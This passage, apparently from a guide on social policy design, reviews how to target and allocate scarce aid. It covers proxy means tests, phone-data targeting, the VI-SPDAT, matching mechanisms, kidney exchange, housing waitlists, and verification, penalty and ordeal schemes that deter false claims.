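In *A Poor Means Test*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) assessed several versions of the test on data from nine African countries. In a summary for the IMF (2017), they report that the test at least halved the inclusion error in most cases, but in doing so excluded many poor people. They also simulated a budget large enough to end poverty if the government knew everyone's consumption. With that budget, no version of the test brought the poverty rate below about three-quarters of its starting level. Giving everyone the same payment, or using a simple scorecard of household demographics, reduced poverty as much or nearly as much.

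The standard tests were worst at reaching the very poorest, partly because predictions from a few assets vary less than real consumption does. A household in extreme poverty therefore tends to get a prediction closer to the average than its real consumption is. Brown and colleagues got better results in most countries with a method that fits the weights to the poor end of the distribution.

The true error rates may be even higher. Gazeaud points out in *A very poor means test* that such studies treat the consumption surveys as free of error, though families may forget or misstate what they ate and bought. Households may also underreport their assets, as they did with televisions in Indonesia.

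An operator can change the label here too. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) keeps the weighted sum of household characteristics, but sets the weights to match how residents of a few sample communities rank their neighbours. The test then predicts what local people regard as need. Most communities avoid the ranking exercise, which takes about half a day and can shame those ranked lowest.

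### Phone records in Togo

When COVID-19 lockdowns began in April 2020, Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. The government launched Novissi, a programme that paid people cash through their mobile phones. It started with people around the capital whose voter registration listed an informal occupation. To reach the rural poor, the government then worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a research team, which reported the results in Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

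The team used wealth estimates from satellite images to pick the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. Within those cantons, a model estimated how poor each phone subscriber was from their phone use. The training data came from a telephone survey of 8,915 subscribers in September 2020. A 40-minute call was too short to measure consumption, so the model was trained to predict each subscriber's score on a proxy means test, which itself captured only about 48% of the variation in consumption.

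The programme could afford to pay 29% of people in the area. The phone model missed 53% of the poorest 29%. Choosing the poorest prefectures would have missed 61%, choosing the poorest cantons 67%, and choosing the people who spent least on their phones 68%. The original rule, based on informal occupations, would have missed 78%, more than the roughly 70% a lottery would have missed. That rule had been used to help people in the capital who had to stop working, but the country's poorest occupational group was farmers.

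These comparisons make the phone model look somewhat better than it is, because it was trained on the same measure that the researchers used to judge it. When they simulated a national programme and used measured consumption as the yardstick, the phone model missed 50% of the poorest, and simply paying agricultural workers missed 48%. A freshly calibrated proxy means test missed 37%, but Togo had no national register to apply one to. When the phone model or its data were about 18 months out of date, the share of payments reaching the poorest fell by 10–14%, which nearly cancelled the model's advantage over choosing by area.

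People also missed out for reasons other than errors in the score. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of attempts succeeded. If these steps were independent of the model's errors, only about 14% of the poorest would have tried to register, succeeded and been correctly selected by the model (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). The share would be lower still after counting those with no phone or voter card. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But in rural areas only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, and a check on subscribers' scores cannot detect that gap.

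### When phone data beat surveys and neighbours

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares phone data with a proxy means test and with the judgement of neighbours in Cox's Bazar, southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly gave 22,000 households about $300 each. The researchers measured consumption in 5,006 households and checked how many of the poorest 21% each method identified.

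The proxy means test found 52%, the phone model 32%, and meetings of 12 to 25 residents 26%. A lottery would have found 21%. The 52% is a best case, because the researchers kept questions that people have reason to lie about. A simpler scorecard of ten questions found 42%. The proxy in the housing example finds 60% of the neediest fifth, which is good by this standard.

The residents may have been judging something other than consumption. At the meetings, they were asked to identify the households with the lowest socioeconomic status, and they favoured widows and widowers. Some of their "errors" could therefore reflect another view of need, though their choices also only weakly matched households' own sense of their wealth.

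More accurate data can cost money that could otherwise go to claimants. In Bangladesh, the proxy means test cost $1.25 per household screened, while scoring one more household by phone data cost almost nothing. For a program with a budget of $5 million and 100,000 households to screen, the test's greater accuracy was worth the cost. The test achieved 58.5% of the welfare gain that perfect knowledge would have brought, compared with 45.1% for phone data. In Togo, where the budget was similar but the test would have cost an estimated $4 for each of 207,000 households, phone data did slightly better, achieving 68.1% of the possible gain compared with 65.7% for the test.

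Which method works best depends largely on the budget per household screened. In Bangladesh, phone data did better below $4 per household, or below $15 if the test cost a more typical $4. In Togo, the thresholds were $31 and $51. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues estimate that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. This estimate may be too high because the Togo data left out households without a matching phone number, which phone data would miss.

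Whether to count people without phones as poor depends on the place. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) found that in Afghanistan, phone data identified the ultra-poor accurately only when households without phones were counted as ultra-poor. In Cox's Bazar, the 4% of households without phones were no poorer than the rest, so treating them as ultra-poor would have wasted money.

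### The VI-SPDAT: need as people report it

Homelessness services often rely on what people say about themselves. Staff with little training can use a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT, in a shelter or on the street. The version for single adults has 35 questions on housing history, risks, social life and daily functioning, and health. Pokharel and colleagues quote two of them: "Where do you sleep most frequently?" and "How long has it been since you lived in permanent, stable housing?" A fixed scheme turns the answers into a score from 0 to 17. More than a thousand communities in North America have used the tool. In Los Angeles, a score of 8 or more once put a person in line for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with case management, and people with the highest scores had priority.

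The score is still a proxy, even though no model learns from a label here. It measures what a person is willing to tell an interviewer, who may be a stranger. It may therefore be unreliable, meaning that the same person might get a different score on another day or from another interviewer. Someone might deny an addiction in one interview and mention it a week later to a caseworker they trust, which could change a 7 to an 8. Even a perfectly repeatable score could measure the wrong thing. Johnston and colleagues cite findings that the VI-SPDAT is a flawed measure both of vulnerability and of the risk that someone will return to homeless services.

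White clients in Los Angeles tended to score higher than others. A difference in average scores does not prove bias, since groups can differ in need, but the city's homeless services agency treated it as a serious problem. Data on who got housing would not have revealed it. A committee of the agency found that Black clients received permanent supportive housing at least at the same rate as other groups, yet returned to homelessness far more often. The score was not the only influence on who got housing, because the staff who matched people to homes also used caseworkers' information and each building's eligibility rules.

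The agency has since stopped ranking people by the score and uses it only as one factor in deciding who is eligible. It has also adopted a revised version of the score meant to measure vulnerability more accurately, and in July 2024 it took over the matching from its eight regions. These changes make a one-point difference matter less for people well above the threshold, but the agency still has to choose among everyone who qualifies.

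Other services have replaced the interview with government records. These services no longer depend on what people will admit, but they face the same problem as the hospital, because someone who has avoided shelters and clinics for years has few records.

### Testing a proxy before relying on it

The operator should start with a random sample of everyone who might have a claim, including people with low scores and people who never applied. Experienced assessors then interview them in depth and estimate need under the written definition, without seeing the scores. Two assessors should evaluate some of the households separately, because if they often disagree, their estimates are not a reliable standard for checking the scores.

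The operator can then apply the real cut-off and calculate both error rates and the need met. It should compare these figures with those for a lottery and for one cheap rule, such as choosing by area. Results from other programmes are comparable only if those programmes serve a similar share of people, since even a lottery reaches more of the poor when there are more places.

The operator should report both errors by group. Suppose 10 of the 20 neediest households in the housing example have long records with social services and the other 10 have almost none. A proxy that identifies nine of the households with long records and three of the others has the same 40% exclusion error as before, but it misses 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. The operator should also compare the groups' average need at the same score, the check that revealed the problem with the hospital software.

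Surveys need to interview extra households from small groups. In a sample of 1,000 households, about 200 belong to the neediest fifth, and an exclusion error of 40% has a margin of about 7 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of those 200, the margin is about 21 points, which is too wide to tell whether the proxy treats the group fairly.

The last check is for need that leaves no record. The operator should list who would be missing from each data source, such as people without a phone, insurance or identity papers, and send assessors to find some of them. Until the assessors report back, the system should treat an empty field as unknown rather than zero. A patient with no hospital visits may be healthy, or may have had no way of getting to a hospital.

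## Choosing an allocation rule: lotteries, queues and matching

An operator with a tested score still needs a rule for using it to assign flats. If the flats were identical, the operator could offer them in order of need. But households care which flat they get, so the rule must also account for their preferences.

Besides strategy-proofness, two properties are useful for comparing rules. An allocation is efficient if no reshuffle would give one household a flat it likes better without giving another a flat it likes less. It respects priority if no household would rather have a flat that went to someone with lower priority. Efficiency in this sense does not depend on need. Giving all 20 flats to households with need 2 is efficient as long as none of them want to swap, because housing anyone else would mean taking a flat from someone.

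All the rules in this table are strategy-proof with respect to preferences.

| Rule | How it works | Efficient | Respects priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Households choose in a random order | Yes | No |
| Weighted lottery | The same, but needier households hold more tickets | Yes | Only on average |
| Serial dictatorship | Households choose in order of need | Yes | Yes |
| Deferred acceptance | Households apply down their lists, and flats go provisionally to the applicant with the highest priority | Not always | Yes |
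| Top trading cycles | Households trade the flats for which they have the highest priority | Yes | Not always |

### Choosing in turn

Suppose households A, B and C, listed from greatest to least need, are waiting for flats X, Y and Z. All three like X best, but A and C prefer Y to Z, while B prefers Z to Y. In a serial dictatorship ordered by need, A chooses first and takes X, B takes Z, and C gets Y.

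No household can gain by misranking the flats. Its ranking doesn't affect its turn or which flats are left by then, and a truthful ranking secures its favourite of those. The result is efficient because A has its favourite and B has its favourite of the rest, so B could do better only by taking X from A. The result also respects priority, since any flat a household would have preferred went to someone who chose earlier and has greater need.

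If the operator draws the order at random instead, the first two arguments still hold but the third fails. A, the neediest household, gets X in only two of the six possible orders.

A weighted lottery is a compromise between an equal lottery and strict order of need. Suppose each household in the housing example gets one ticket per point of need, and the operator draws until 20 households have won. In a typical pool, a household with need 9 has about a 37% chance of a flat, one with need 6 a 26% chance, and one with need 2 a 10% chance. The draw meets about 123 points of need on average, compared with 92 for an equal lottery and 180 for strict order of need. That is a large sacrifice for giving everyone some chance, though the rule comes close to Broome's idea of satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

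### When priorities differ from flat to flat

An operator may want to rank households differently for different flats. A ground-floor flat might go first to people who struggle with stairs, and a flat near a hospital to people who need frequent treatment. The operator then has no single order in which households can choose.

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, handles this in rounds:

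1. Each household applies for its favourite flat.
2. For each flat, the operator provisionally accepts the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others.
3. Each rejected household applies for the next flat on its list. The operator again accepts the applicant with the highest priority, even if this means rejecting someone it had accepted earlier.
4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

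Suppose households D, E and F are waiting for flat P on the ground floor, flat Q near the hospital, and flat R. The order of priority is D, F, E for P and E, D, F for Q. D likes Q best, then P. E and F like P best, then Q. All three like R least. In the first round, D gets Q provisionally, and F gets P ahead of E. E then applies for Q and displaces D, who applies for P and displaces F. F applies for Q but has lower priority than E, so F gets R.

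This respects priority, because a household that misses a flat has lost it to someone with higher priority. Households can also safely rank flats honestly, because one that tries for a popular flat and fails has the same priority for its next choice as if it had applied there first. But the result is not efficient, since D has P, E has Q, and each would rather have the other's flat.

Top trading cycles would let them swap. The operator draws an arrow from each household to its favourite remaining flat, and from each flat to the household with the highest priority for it. Following the arrows always leads to a loop, here from D to Q to E to P and back to D. The operator gives every household in a loop the flat it points to, removes those households and flats, and repeats the process with the rest. The result is efficient because each household gets its favourite of the flats that remain. A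 household cannot gain by misranking the flats, because any flat it would have preferred was assigned in an earlier loop, which would have formed however that household had ranked them.

F now has a fair complaint, because F wanted the ground-floor flat and E, who manages stairs better, has it. Deferred acceptance is usually the better choice for a need-based objective, provided the priorities reflect need.

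Many operators will not have to choose between deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, because the two give the same result when applicants are ranked the same way for every object, as Pereyra and Silva (2020) note in *Optimal object assignment mechanisms with imperfect type verification*. With one need score for all flats, both let households choose in order of need.

### A false claim of need still pays

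In the example with flats X, Y and Z, suppose the operator accepts each household's stated need without checking it. C claims the highest need, chooses first and gets X instead of Y, which leaves A with Y instead of X.

Strategy-proofness in these rules removes the incentive to misreport preferences but not the incentive to misreport need, because the rules take the priority ranking as given. For example, *A Matching Mechanism for Provision of Housing to the Marginalized* (2022) describes a rule that matches homeless people to housing according to their preferences and a priority ranking, which it assumes already exists and is based on factors such as family size, health risk and time spent waiting. An operator that adopts such a rule still has to verify the facts behind the ranking.

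Scores will contain errors even after verification. Pereyra and Silva show that serving the highest scores first is then not the best rule if the goods differ in quality. Their best rule lets applicants choose a track before their scores are measured. A riskier track requires a lower score for the best goods but a higher score to get anything at all. People with a strong case are more willing to choose it because they are more confident of scoring well, so their choice gives the operator information that the score lacks. Hungarian university admissions work similarly, offering a harder exam that can earn extra points.

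This would be difficult to use for housing because some applicants would get nothing while less desirable flats stood empty. The model also assumes that the strongest claimants care proportionally at least as much as others about getting the better good. But Tokarski cites evidence that poorer applicants for affordable housing are less choosy.

### Kidney exchange and the pairs that hospitals keep back

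In kidney exchange, participants both supply and receive the kidneys. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but has the wrong blood or tissue type. Two such patient–donor pairs can swap if each donor is compatible with the other's patient. Longer loops are also possible, but they usually include no more than three pairs because the operations take place at the same time. A donor with no particular patient in mind can start a chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) puts the US total at about 800 transplants a year.

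A central exchange finds more matches when it has more pairs to choose from, but hospitals decide which pairs to enter. *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2014) explains why a hospital might withhold some. Suppose a hospital has two pairs that can swap with each other. If it enters both, the exchange may find that combining one of them with two pairs from another hospital produces three transplants instead of two, but then only one of the first hospital's patients receives a kidney. The hospital does better for its own patients by arranging easy swaps itself and entering only the pairs that are hard to match.

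Easy-to-match pairs are the ones that patients at other hospitals most need. A donor with blood type O can give to patients of any blood type if their tissues are compatible, but a patient with type O can receive only from a type O donor. If a hospital uses a type O kidney for a patient who could easily have found another, someone elsewhere may go without. Agarwal and colleagues found that 62% of US exchange transplants involved patients and donors from the same hospital, and that these exchanges often matched easy donors with easy patients. They estimate that fixing the market would add 240 to 500 transplants a year.

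One remedy is to guarantee each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. According to *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024), no rule that gives this guarantee and is also strategy-proof for hospitals can ensure more than half the maximum number of transplants in the worst case. But losses that large are rare. When Ashlagi and Roth simulated 16 hospitals with an average of ten pairs each, the guarantee reduced the number of transplants only from 88.8 to 88.1. The loss could be much larger if hospitals had no guarantee and withheld their easy-to-match pairs.

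Ashlagi and Roth also propose a bonus mechanism, which they compare to a frequent-flyer scheme, to encourage hospitals to enter all their pairs. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this mechanism could still be inefficient when pairs arrive over time. They propose giving hospitals points based on how many extra transplants each pair makes possible. Existing platforms in effect reward a hospital according to its own patient's chance of a match, which can be very different from the number of transplants the pair adds.

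Better rewards may not be enough, since hospitals bear most of the costs of participating but receive only some of the benefits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest subsidies or a requirement to participate, alongside new rules. Ashlagi and Roth doubt that a requirement would be easy to pass, because hospitals need discretion in how they treat individual patients.

### What housing waiting lists reveal and distort

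Flats become vacant one at a time, so a housing authority also has to decide what happens when a household turns one down. Some US authorities, such as Miami's, offer applicants the first available flat and remove them from the list if they refuse. In Amsterdam, according to the University of Minnesota's *Evening the Odds*, applicants keep their place until they find a flat that suits them.

A refusal penalty makes it hard to learn what people want, because most people will accept almost anything when the next offer may be years away. In a 2019 article for INFORMS, the operations research society, Nick Arnosti and Peng Shi note that accepting a flat often shows only that it was better than the family's current situation.

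A separate lottery for each building has the same effect. Arnosti and Shi prove in *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation* that, in their model, it leads to the same outcomes as a waiting list that removes people who refuse an offer. When the odds in each lottery are poor, people apply for buildings they don't much like. The paper's remedy is a common lottery, which gives each household one number that counts for every building. Households with good numbers can then be selective, and those with poor numbers learn that they are unlikely to get the most popular buildings.

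However, penalties can help to target need. Households with decent alternatives are more likely to refuse a poor match and leave the list, which frees flats for households that have to accept what they are offered. Arnosti and Shi show that when many applicants have low need, improving the match between households and flats makes targeting worse. Targeting matters more than matching if a few households are far worse off than the rest. If all the applicants have high need, a common lottery does better at both.

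In *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, Waldinger (2019) used waiting-list records from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to estimate the size of this trade-off. He simulated ending applicants' choice between developments. In his simulation, the flats went to somewhat poorer households, with tenants' average income falling from $18,252 to $16,903. But the share of tenants living in their first-choice development fell from 52% to 8%, and the value of each flat to its tenant fell by more than 30%.

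Giving priority to lower-income applicants also directed flats to poorer households, with little effect on match quality. Waldinger concludes that an authority should remove choice only as a last resort, after it has used what it can observe about applicants. Los Angeles offered no choice and gave priority to economically self-sufficient applicants. In Cambridge, however much weight the city gave to helping the poor, some alternative would have been better than this combination. His simulations assume that households do not change their incomes to gain priority.

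*Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists* (Leshno, 2022) gives another reason to let people refuse flats. When a list is very long, someone will accept each flat, and each flat ends one household's wait. Total waiting is the same whoever accepts it, so what matters is whether the flat suits them. A household that turns down an unsuitable flat lets someone else move in sooner.

In Leshno's model, waiting time works like a price, with longer waits for more popular flats. Unlike a well-set price, it also varies by chance. If several flats in the north of a city come up in a row, the queue for the south grows, and a household that prefers the south may settle for the north. This can happen even when supply and demand for each area balance over time. Leshno suggests putting households that decline a flat into a pool for the type they want, and drawing at random from that pool when a flat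 of that type becomes available. This evens out expected waits and leads to fewer mismatches. He assumes that waiting is equally hard on every household, so an operator with a need score should draw only among households with similar need.

Real applicants also make mistakes. In *Choice Errors and Choice Restrictions in Public Housing Allocation*, Naik and Thakral (2026) compare the US practice of limiting refusals with the system that about 92% of UK councils use. In the UK system, applicants can express interest in a few vacancies each week, usually three, and each flat goes to the interested household with the highest priority. They simulated both systems using vacancy data from a London council and a choice experiment with 587 current or recent social housing residents.

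When applicants made no mistakes, the US system produced an average benefit worth £2,300 per applicant, slightly more than the UK system's £2,150. The UK system was better for the tenth of applicants with the highest priority, who could wait for a good flat. But its benefit fell much more when applicants misjudged their chances and used their bids on flats they were unlikely to get. For a need-based objective, the benefit to high-priority applicants may justify the UK system, especially if the council shows applicants their realistic chances.

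Authorities commonly rank households of equal priority by time waited, but waiting time reflects more than patience or need. Cambridge could remove applicants who did not respond to its letters, a rule that is hardest on people without a stable address. Applicants there were also more likely to choose a development if a letter told them they were near the top of its list, so their final choice partly reflected how long they were prepared to wait. *Strategic Waiting in Centralized Matching* (2023) cites a study by Lee, Ferdowsian and Yap in which building more public housing did not shorten waits, because households strategically delayed applying.

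### Dividing supplies among agencies

Unlike flats, food, medicine and protective equipment are goods an operator can divide, so it has to decide how much to give each agency, often before knowing what later agencies will need. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and relied on health facilities' own reports of need. The US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states may have asked for more supplies than they needed.

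If an operator plans to meet half of every request, clinics have a motive to overstate their needs. A clinic that needs 60 boxes can ask for 120 and receive all 60, which leaves less for the clinics that come later.

Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, study an operator that visits agencies one after another. It knows roughly how much agencies tend to need, but only the agency knows its own need, d. If the agency receives an amount x, the result is worth

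min(x, d) − α × max(x − d, 0)

to it. Every unit up to d is worth 1, and every unit beyond d costs α in storage or waste. The operator wants to avoid leaving any agency with a low fill rate, the share of its need that it receives.

Honest reports are possible here because agencies don't want unlimited amounts. A household wants a flat whatever its need, but a clinic that needs 25 boxes would rather not have 60. If agencies could sell or stockpile the surplus at a profit, they would all ask for as much as they could get.

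The simplest rule that gives agencies no reason to exaggerate their needs is a cap, which gives each agency what it asks for up to a fixed limit, C. With a cap of 40 boxes, a clinic that needs 25 asks for 25 and gets them. A clinic that needs 60 gets 40 whether it asks for 60 or 120. The drawback is that the agencies with the greatest needs have the lowest fill rates.

Salamat and colleagues show that every honest rule in this setting is equivalent to offering a menu of permitted amounts and giving each agency the one it likes best. A cap permits any amount from zero to C. Other menus have gaps, such as one that offers up to 20 boxes or exactly 40. A clinic that needs 35 would then take 40 if a surplus caused it little trouble, and the operator would lose five boxes that someone else could have used.

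This is why a cap works best when surplus does the agency little harm. With two agencies, Salamat and colleagues prove that a cap is the best honest rule if α is below a threshold that depends on how the first agency's need is distributed. If larger needs are at least as likely as smaller ones, the threshold is 1, the point at which a surplus unit does as much harm as a useful unit does good. For the last agency in line, a cap is always best, because there is nobody left to save supplies for. The proof does not extend directly to more than two agencies.

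When surplus is a burden to agencies, leaving a gap in the menu of allowed amounts can save supplies. In one example with α = 10, the best cap scored about 0.35 on the operator's fill-rate objective, while a menu allowing any amount up to 0.071, or exactly 0.176, scored about 0.37. An agency that needs 0.15 takes 0.071 from this menu to avoid the surplus it would have with 0.176, which leaves more for the next agency. The improvement is small, and a cap is much easier to explain.

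Salamat and colleagues also simulated 1,440 scenarios with three agencies to measure the loss when an operator designs its rule for honest agencies but they report strategically. The loss was largest when supply was tight but not extremely scarce. With enough to cover 40% of expected need, the average gap between the values achieved with honest and strategic agencies was 36.4%. The loss is smaller when supplies are scarcer, because the rule already limits large requests, and when they are plentiful, because agencies get what they need without exaggerating.

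The best honest rule recovered only part of the loss. When the penalty for surplus was low (α = 0.1), it improved on the naive rule by an average of 12.0% if needs varied little between agencies and 7.9% if they varied a lot. These simulations assume that every agency exaggerates whenever it would benefit, so an operator whose agencies are mostly honest would lose less by accepting their reports.

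## Making false claims unprofitable: checks, penalties and ordeals

A housing authority has to ensure that a household can expect to lose more than it gains by making a false claim. Capping requests does not help, because every household wants exactly one flat.

### How many awards to check

Count a flat as worth 1 to any household. Suppose a household with need 2 would get a flat by claiming need 9 and nothing by telling the truth. The operator checks each award with probability p. If it finds a lie, it takes back the flat and withdraws future rights worth L, perhaps by barring the household from the list for some years. On average, lying brings

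(1 − p) × 1 − p × L

which is zero or less once p reaches 1/(1 + L). If L is 3, p must be at least 1/4, so five random checks on 20 awards are enough. If L is 0, the operator has to check all 20. The choice of awards must also be unpredictable, which is one reason to be careful with automated fraud detection.

Heavier penalties save staff time because fewer checks are needed, but they don't reduce the expected harm to honest people from faulty checks. Suppose a check wrongly fails one honest household in ten. With L at 0, the 20 checks fail two honest households on average, and each loses a flat. With L at 3, the five checks fail 0.5 honest households on average, and each loses the equivalent of four flats. The expected harm is equivalent to two flats in both cases, but the heavier penalty concentrates it on fewer people. Only more accurate checks or a working appeal will reduce the expected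 harm.

Checks also miss some lies. If a check detects 80% of them, p must be at least 1/(0.8 × (1 + L)), which means six or seven checks when L is 3. When L is 0, applicants still gain on average by lying, even if the operator checks everyone. L is also lower for some people, such as an elderly applicant who will never move again and so has few future rights to lose. A family barred for lying may still be in need, in which case the penalty works against the objective.

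Some false claims need no checking. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2019) calls a false report harmless if the person making it cannot benefit. For example, a household with need 9 gains nothing by claiming 6, so the operator can ignore understatement. The paper finds that many false reports are harmless under rules without random draws, but few are under rules where honesty is the best choice only on average. Adding a lottery to a priority rule may therefore increase the amount of checking needed.

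### Checking before the award

When checks are expensive, the operator must decide which claims are worth checking. Ben-Porath and colleagues solve this problem for a single good, assuming that a check reveals the truth and that a liar loses only the good. Suppose households A, B and C want one flat, their needs follow the proportions in the housing example, and a check costs the equivalent of 1 point of need. The solution improves on a simple rule in stages.

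1. The operator always checks the highest claim and awards the flat if the claim is true. Nobody can win by lying. The neediest of three households has an average need of 6.96, so the result is worth 5.96 after the cost of the check.
2. If all three claim need 2, a check is pointless, and the operator can give the flat to any of them. This raises the average to 6.09.
3. The operator names A in advance as the favoured household, which gets the flat whenever B and C both claim need 2. A's own claim makes no difference in that case, so the operator need not check it even if A claims 9. The average rises to 6.21.

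A lottery would bring 4.6. At the last stage, a household still cannot gain by lying, even if it knows the other claims. A either gets the flat whatever it says or has to pass a check to win, and B and C can win only by passing a check.

The remaining choice is how strong a claim from B or C must be to trigger a check. Let t be a household's need and c the cost of a check. Ben-Porath and colleagues first find the number t\* that satisfies

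E(t) = E(max{t, t\*}) − c

and then set the threshold at t\* − c. In the example, 4.6 = (3.6 + 0.5t\*) − 1, so t\* is 4 and the threshold is 3. A claim of 6 or 9 exceeds this after subtracting the cost of a check, and a claim of 2 does not. If a check cost more than 4.4 points, the gap between the highest need and the average, the operator would do best to give A the flat and check nobody.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule in their model is of this kind or a random mixture of such rules. The best household to favour is one that is expensive to check, has a high expected need, or has a need the operator can already predict well. Favouring households that are expensive to check gives people a reason to make themselves hard to check. Naming a favourite would also be difficult to defend in public housing, though an operator could draw the favourite by lot if the households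 were similar. A more natural version gives the flat by default to whoever has waited longest. If someone claims a special need, the operator checks the claim before granting it.

With a penalty worth L, the operator can carry out each of these checks with probability 1/(1 + L) instead of certainty, as in the arithmetic above. But no penalty helps with facts that a check cannot reveal. If no examination can detect an applicant's pain, a rule that gives weight to the claim will reward anyone who makes it. The operator can only use the average need of people with the same verifiable facts, which understates the need of those whose pain is real.

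### Checking after the award

Sometimes the operator learns that a household lied only after the household has moved in, and can then take back only part of what it gave. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) study this case in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. Let k be the share of the good's value that a liar expects to lose. k is below 1 if the liar enjoys the flat for a while, if a court may block the eviction, or if the operator may never find out about the lie.

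Serving the highest claims first then becomes a lottery, because households with need 2 do better by claiming 9 and accepting the penalty, and others have to do the same. The remedy is to give low claims at least 1 − k times the chance that high claims get. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk describe the best rule for a large pool as a lottery in which claims above a threshold get a full set of tickets and claims below it get a fraction 1 − k of that number.

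Their model has one good, but they note that it extends easily to several. Suppose k is 0.75 and the housing example has its typical mix of households. The 20 households with need 9 each get one ticket and the other 80 each get a quarter of a ticket, which makes 40 tickets for 20 flats. Each household with need 9 has a 50% chance of getting a flat, and each of the others has a 12.5% chance. If a household with need 2 lied, its chance would rise to 50% but it would keep only a quarter of the flat's value, so it would gain nothing. The flats meet 125 points of need.

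If k is only 0.5, the best bar falls below need 6 and the total drops to 109, not far above the lottery's 92. If k is 1, the total is 180. Raising recovery from three-quarters to full therefore adds more to the total than raising it from zero to three-quarters. An operator that relies on later checks should therefore make them soon after people move in.

The same idea helps an operator that could recover the whole flat but cannot afford enough checks. With L at 0 and a budget for ten checks, it could give households that claim need 9 a 60% chance of a flat and everyone else 10%, then check ten of the 12 winners who claimed 9. A household that lied would have a 10% chance of keeping a flat, the same as if it had been honest. The flats would meet 136 points of need. Each check adds 4.4 points, because it lets the operator give one flat to a household with need 9 instead of a random household.

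### When the claim sets a payment

Benefits are different because one person's claim need not displace another's, and the operator wants each payment to match the true entitlement. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how few claims an operator can check while ensuring that truthful reporting is always each person's best choice and never leaves an honest person worse off. Their main example is a home exam in which students report their own scores, but the rule also applies to payments.

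Suppose a benefit pays up to £100 a week. The operator pays £40 without a check to anyone who claims £40 or less. It checks a larger claim of £t with probability

(t − 40) / (t + F)

where F is the fine for lying, on top of losing the payment. With no fine, it checks 20% of £50 claims and 60% of £100 claims. A liar expects £40 from either, which is no more than an honest person receives. A fine of £50 reduces the checks on £100 claims to 40%. The price of this scheme is overpaying people who are entitled to less than £40. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule meeting their conditions can overpay less without checking more. If some people are entitled to nothing and there is no fine, eliminating overpayment means checking everyone.

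They also apply the rule to US income tax brackets from 2013, with the loss of all income as the penalty for cheating. Auditing 30% of people would be enough to charge everyone the right tax. Capping the top rate at 25% would cut audits to 14.6% but would undercharge people in higher brackets.

These results assume that a check reveals the exact truth. When checks are noisy, Meir and colleagues turn to proper scoring rules, which are formulas that reward people for reporting what they really expect. A simple one charges the squared gap between a claim r and the assessor's finding s. If findings average out to the true level t, the expected charge is

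(r − t)² + the variance of s

which is lowest when r equals t. Small discrepancies cost little, so an assessor's ordinary error does not ruin anyone. But honest people still pay the variance on average, and the operator has to compensate them or accept that they will sometimes lose. Meir and colleagues do not claim that their rules for noisy checks are optimal. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that their own rule stays at least close to optimal when the noise is very small or very large, but they do not work out the range in between.

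### Asking the other claimants

Neighbours may know who is in trouble without any paperwork, but they may want the same flat. Niemeyer and Preusser cite studies in which people competing for business loans and promotions gave dishonest assessments of their rivals. A jury of people who are ineligible for the good removes this motive to lie, but it also means the jurors cannot receive the good.

Their alternative lets every household both report and compete. The operator ranks households by what others say about them and picks one at random from those above a cut-off. That household gets the flat only if it would still have made the cut had it spoken well of its rivals. Otherwise, its place depended on its own reports, and the operator withholds the flat. Households therefore cannot improve their own chances by criticising a neighbour.

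A withheld flat helps nobody, so this works best when each person's reports affect only a small part of the ranking, as in a large community where people know only their near neighbours. The guarantee covers only individuals acting alone, so two friends could still agree to praise each other. Neighbours also have to know who is in need, and in Cox's Bazar, residents' meetings did little better than a lottery at finding the poorest households.

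### When a burden sorts people

An ordeal can deter false claims without an inspector. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) give the basic argument in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. If one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a transfer and another would gain 10, a requirement that takes 11 units from each will deter only the second. Long forms, menial work requirements and lower-quality goods may have this effect. A low-income family loses little if part of a cash grant comes as modest housing that it would have rented anyway, while someone with a hidden income values that housing at less than it costs.

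The burden can cancel most of the gain. Suppose each household in the housing example values a flat at its own level of need, and queuing imposes a burden of 1 point. The 50 households with need 2 stay away, because a 40% chance of a flat is worth only 0.8 points to them. The other 50 queue, and a lottery among them meets 144 points of need. Subtracting their combined burden of 50 points leaves 94, barely more than an open lottery achieves without a queue.

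For Nichols and Zeckhauser, an ordeal succeeds only if its burden falls much more heavily on impostors than on the people the programme is for. If the burden of queuing is only 0.3 points for households with need 6 or 9, the net result rises to 129. If it is 5 points for the neediest households, because they are ill or have nobody to mind the children, they drop out, and the queue becomes short enough that about ten households with need 2 join it. The flats then meet 100 points of need, and the net result is 60, well below the lottery's.

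An operator that does not know which pattern holds has a good reason to avoid ordeals. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) finds that a lottery with no queue is the most robust rule for a regulator who knows how long people are willing to wait but not how this relates to how much of a burden waiting is for them. Governments that give out cash can also reach the poor through income tax. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) shows that an ordeal is worth adding to a tax system only if it sorts people in the right direction and makes the tax better at distinguishing between them.

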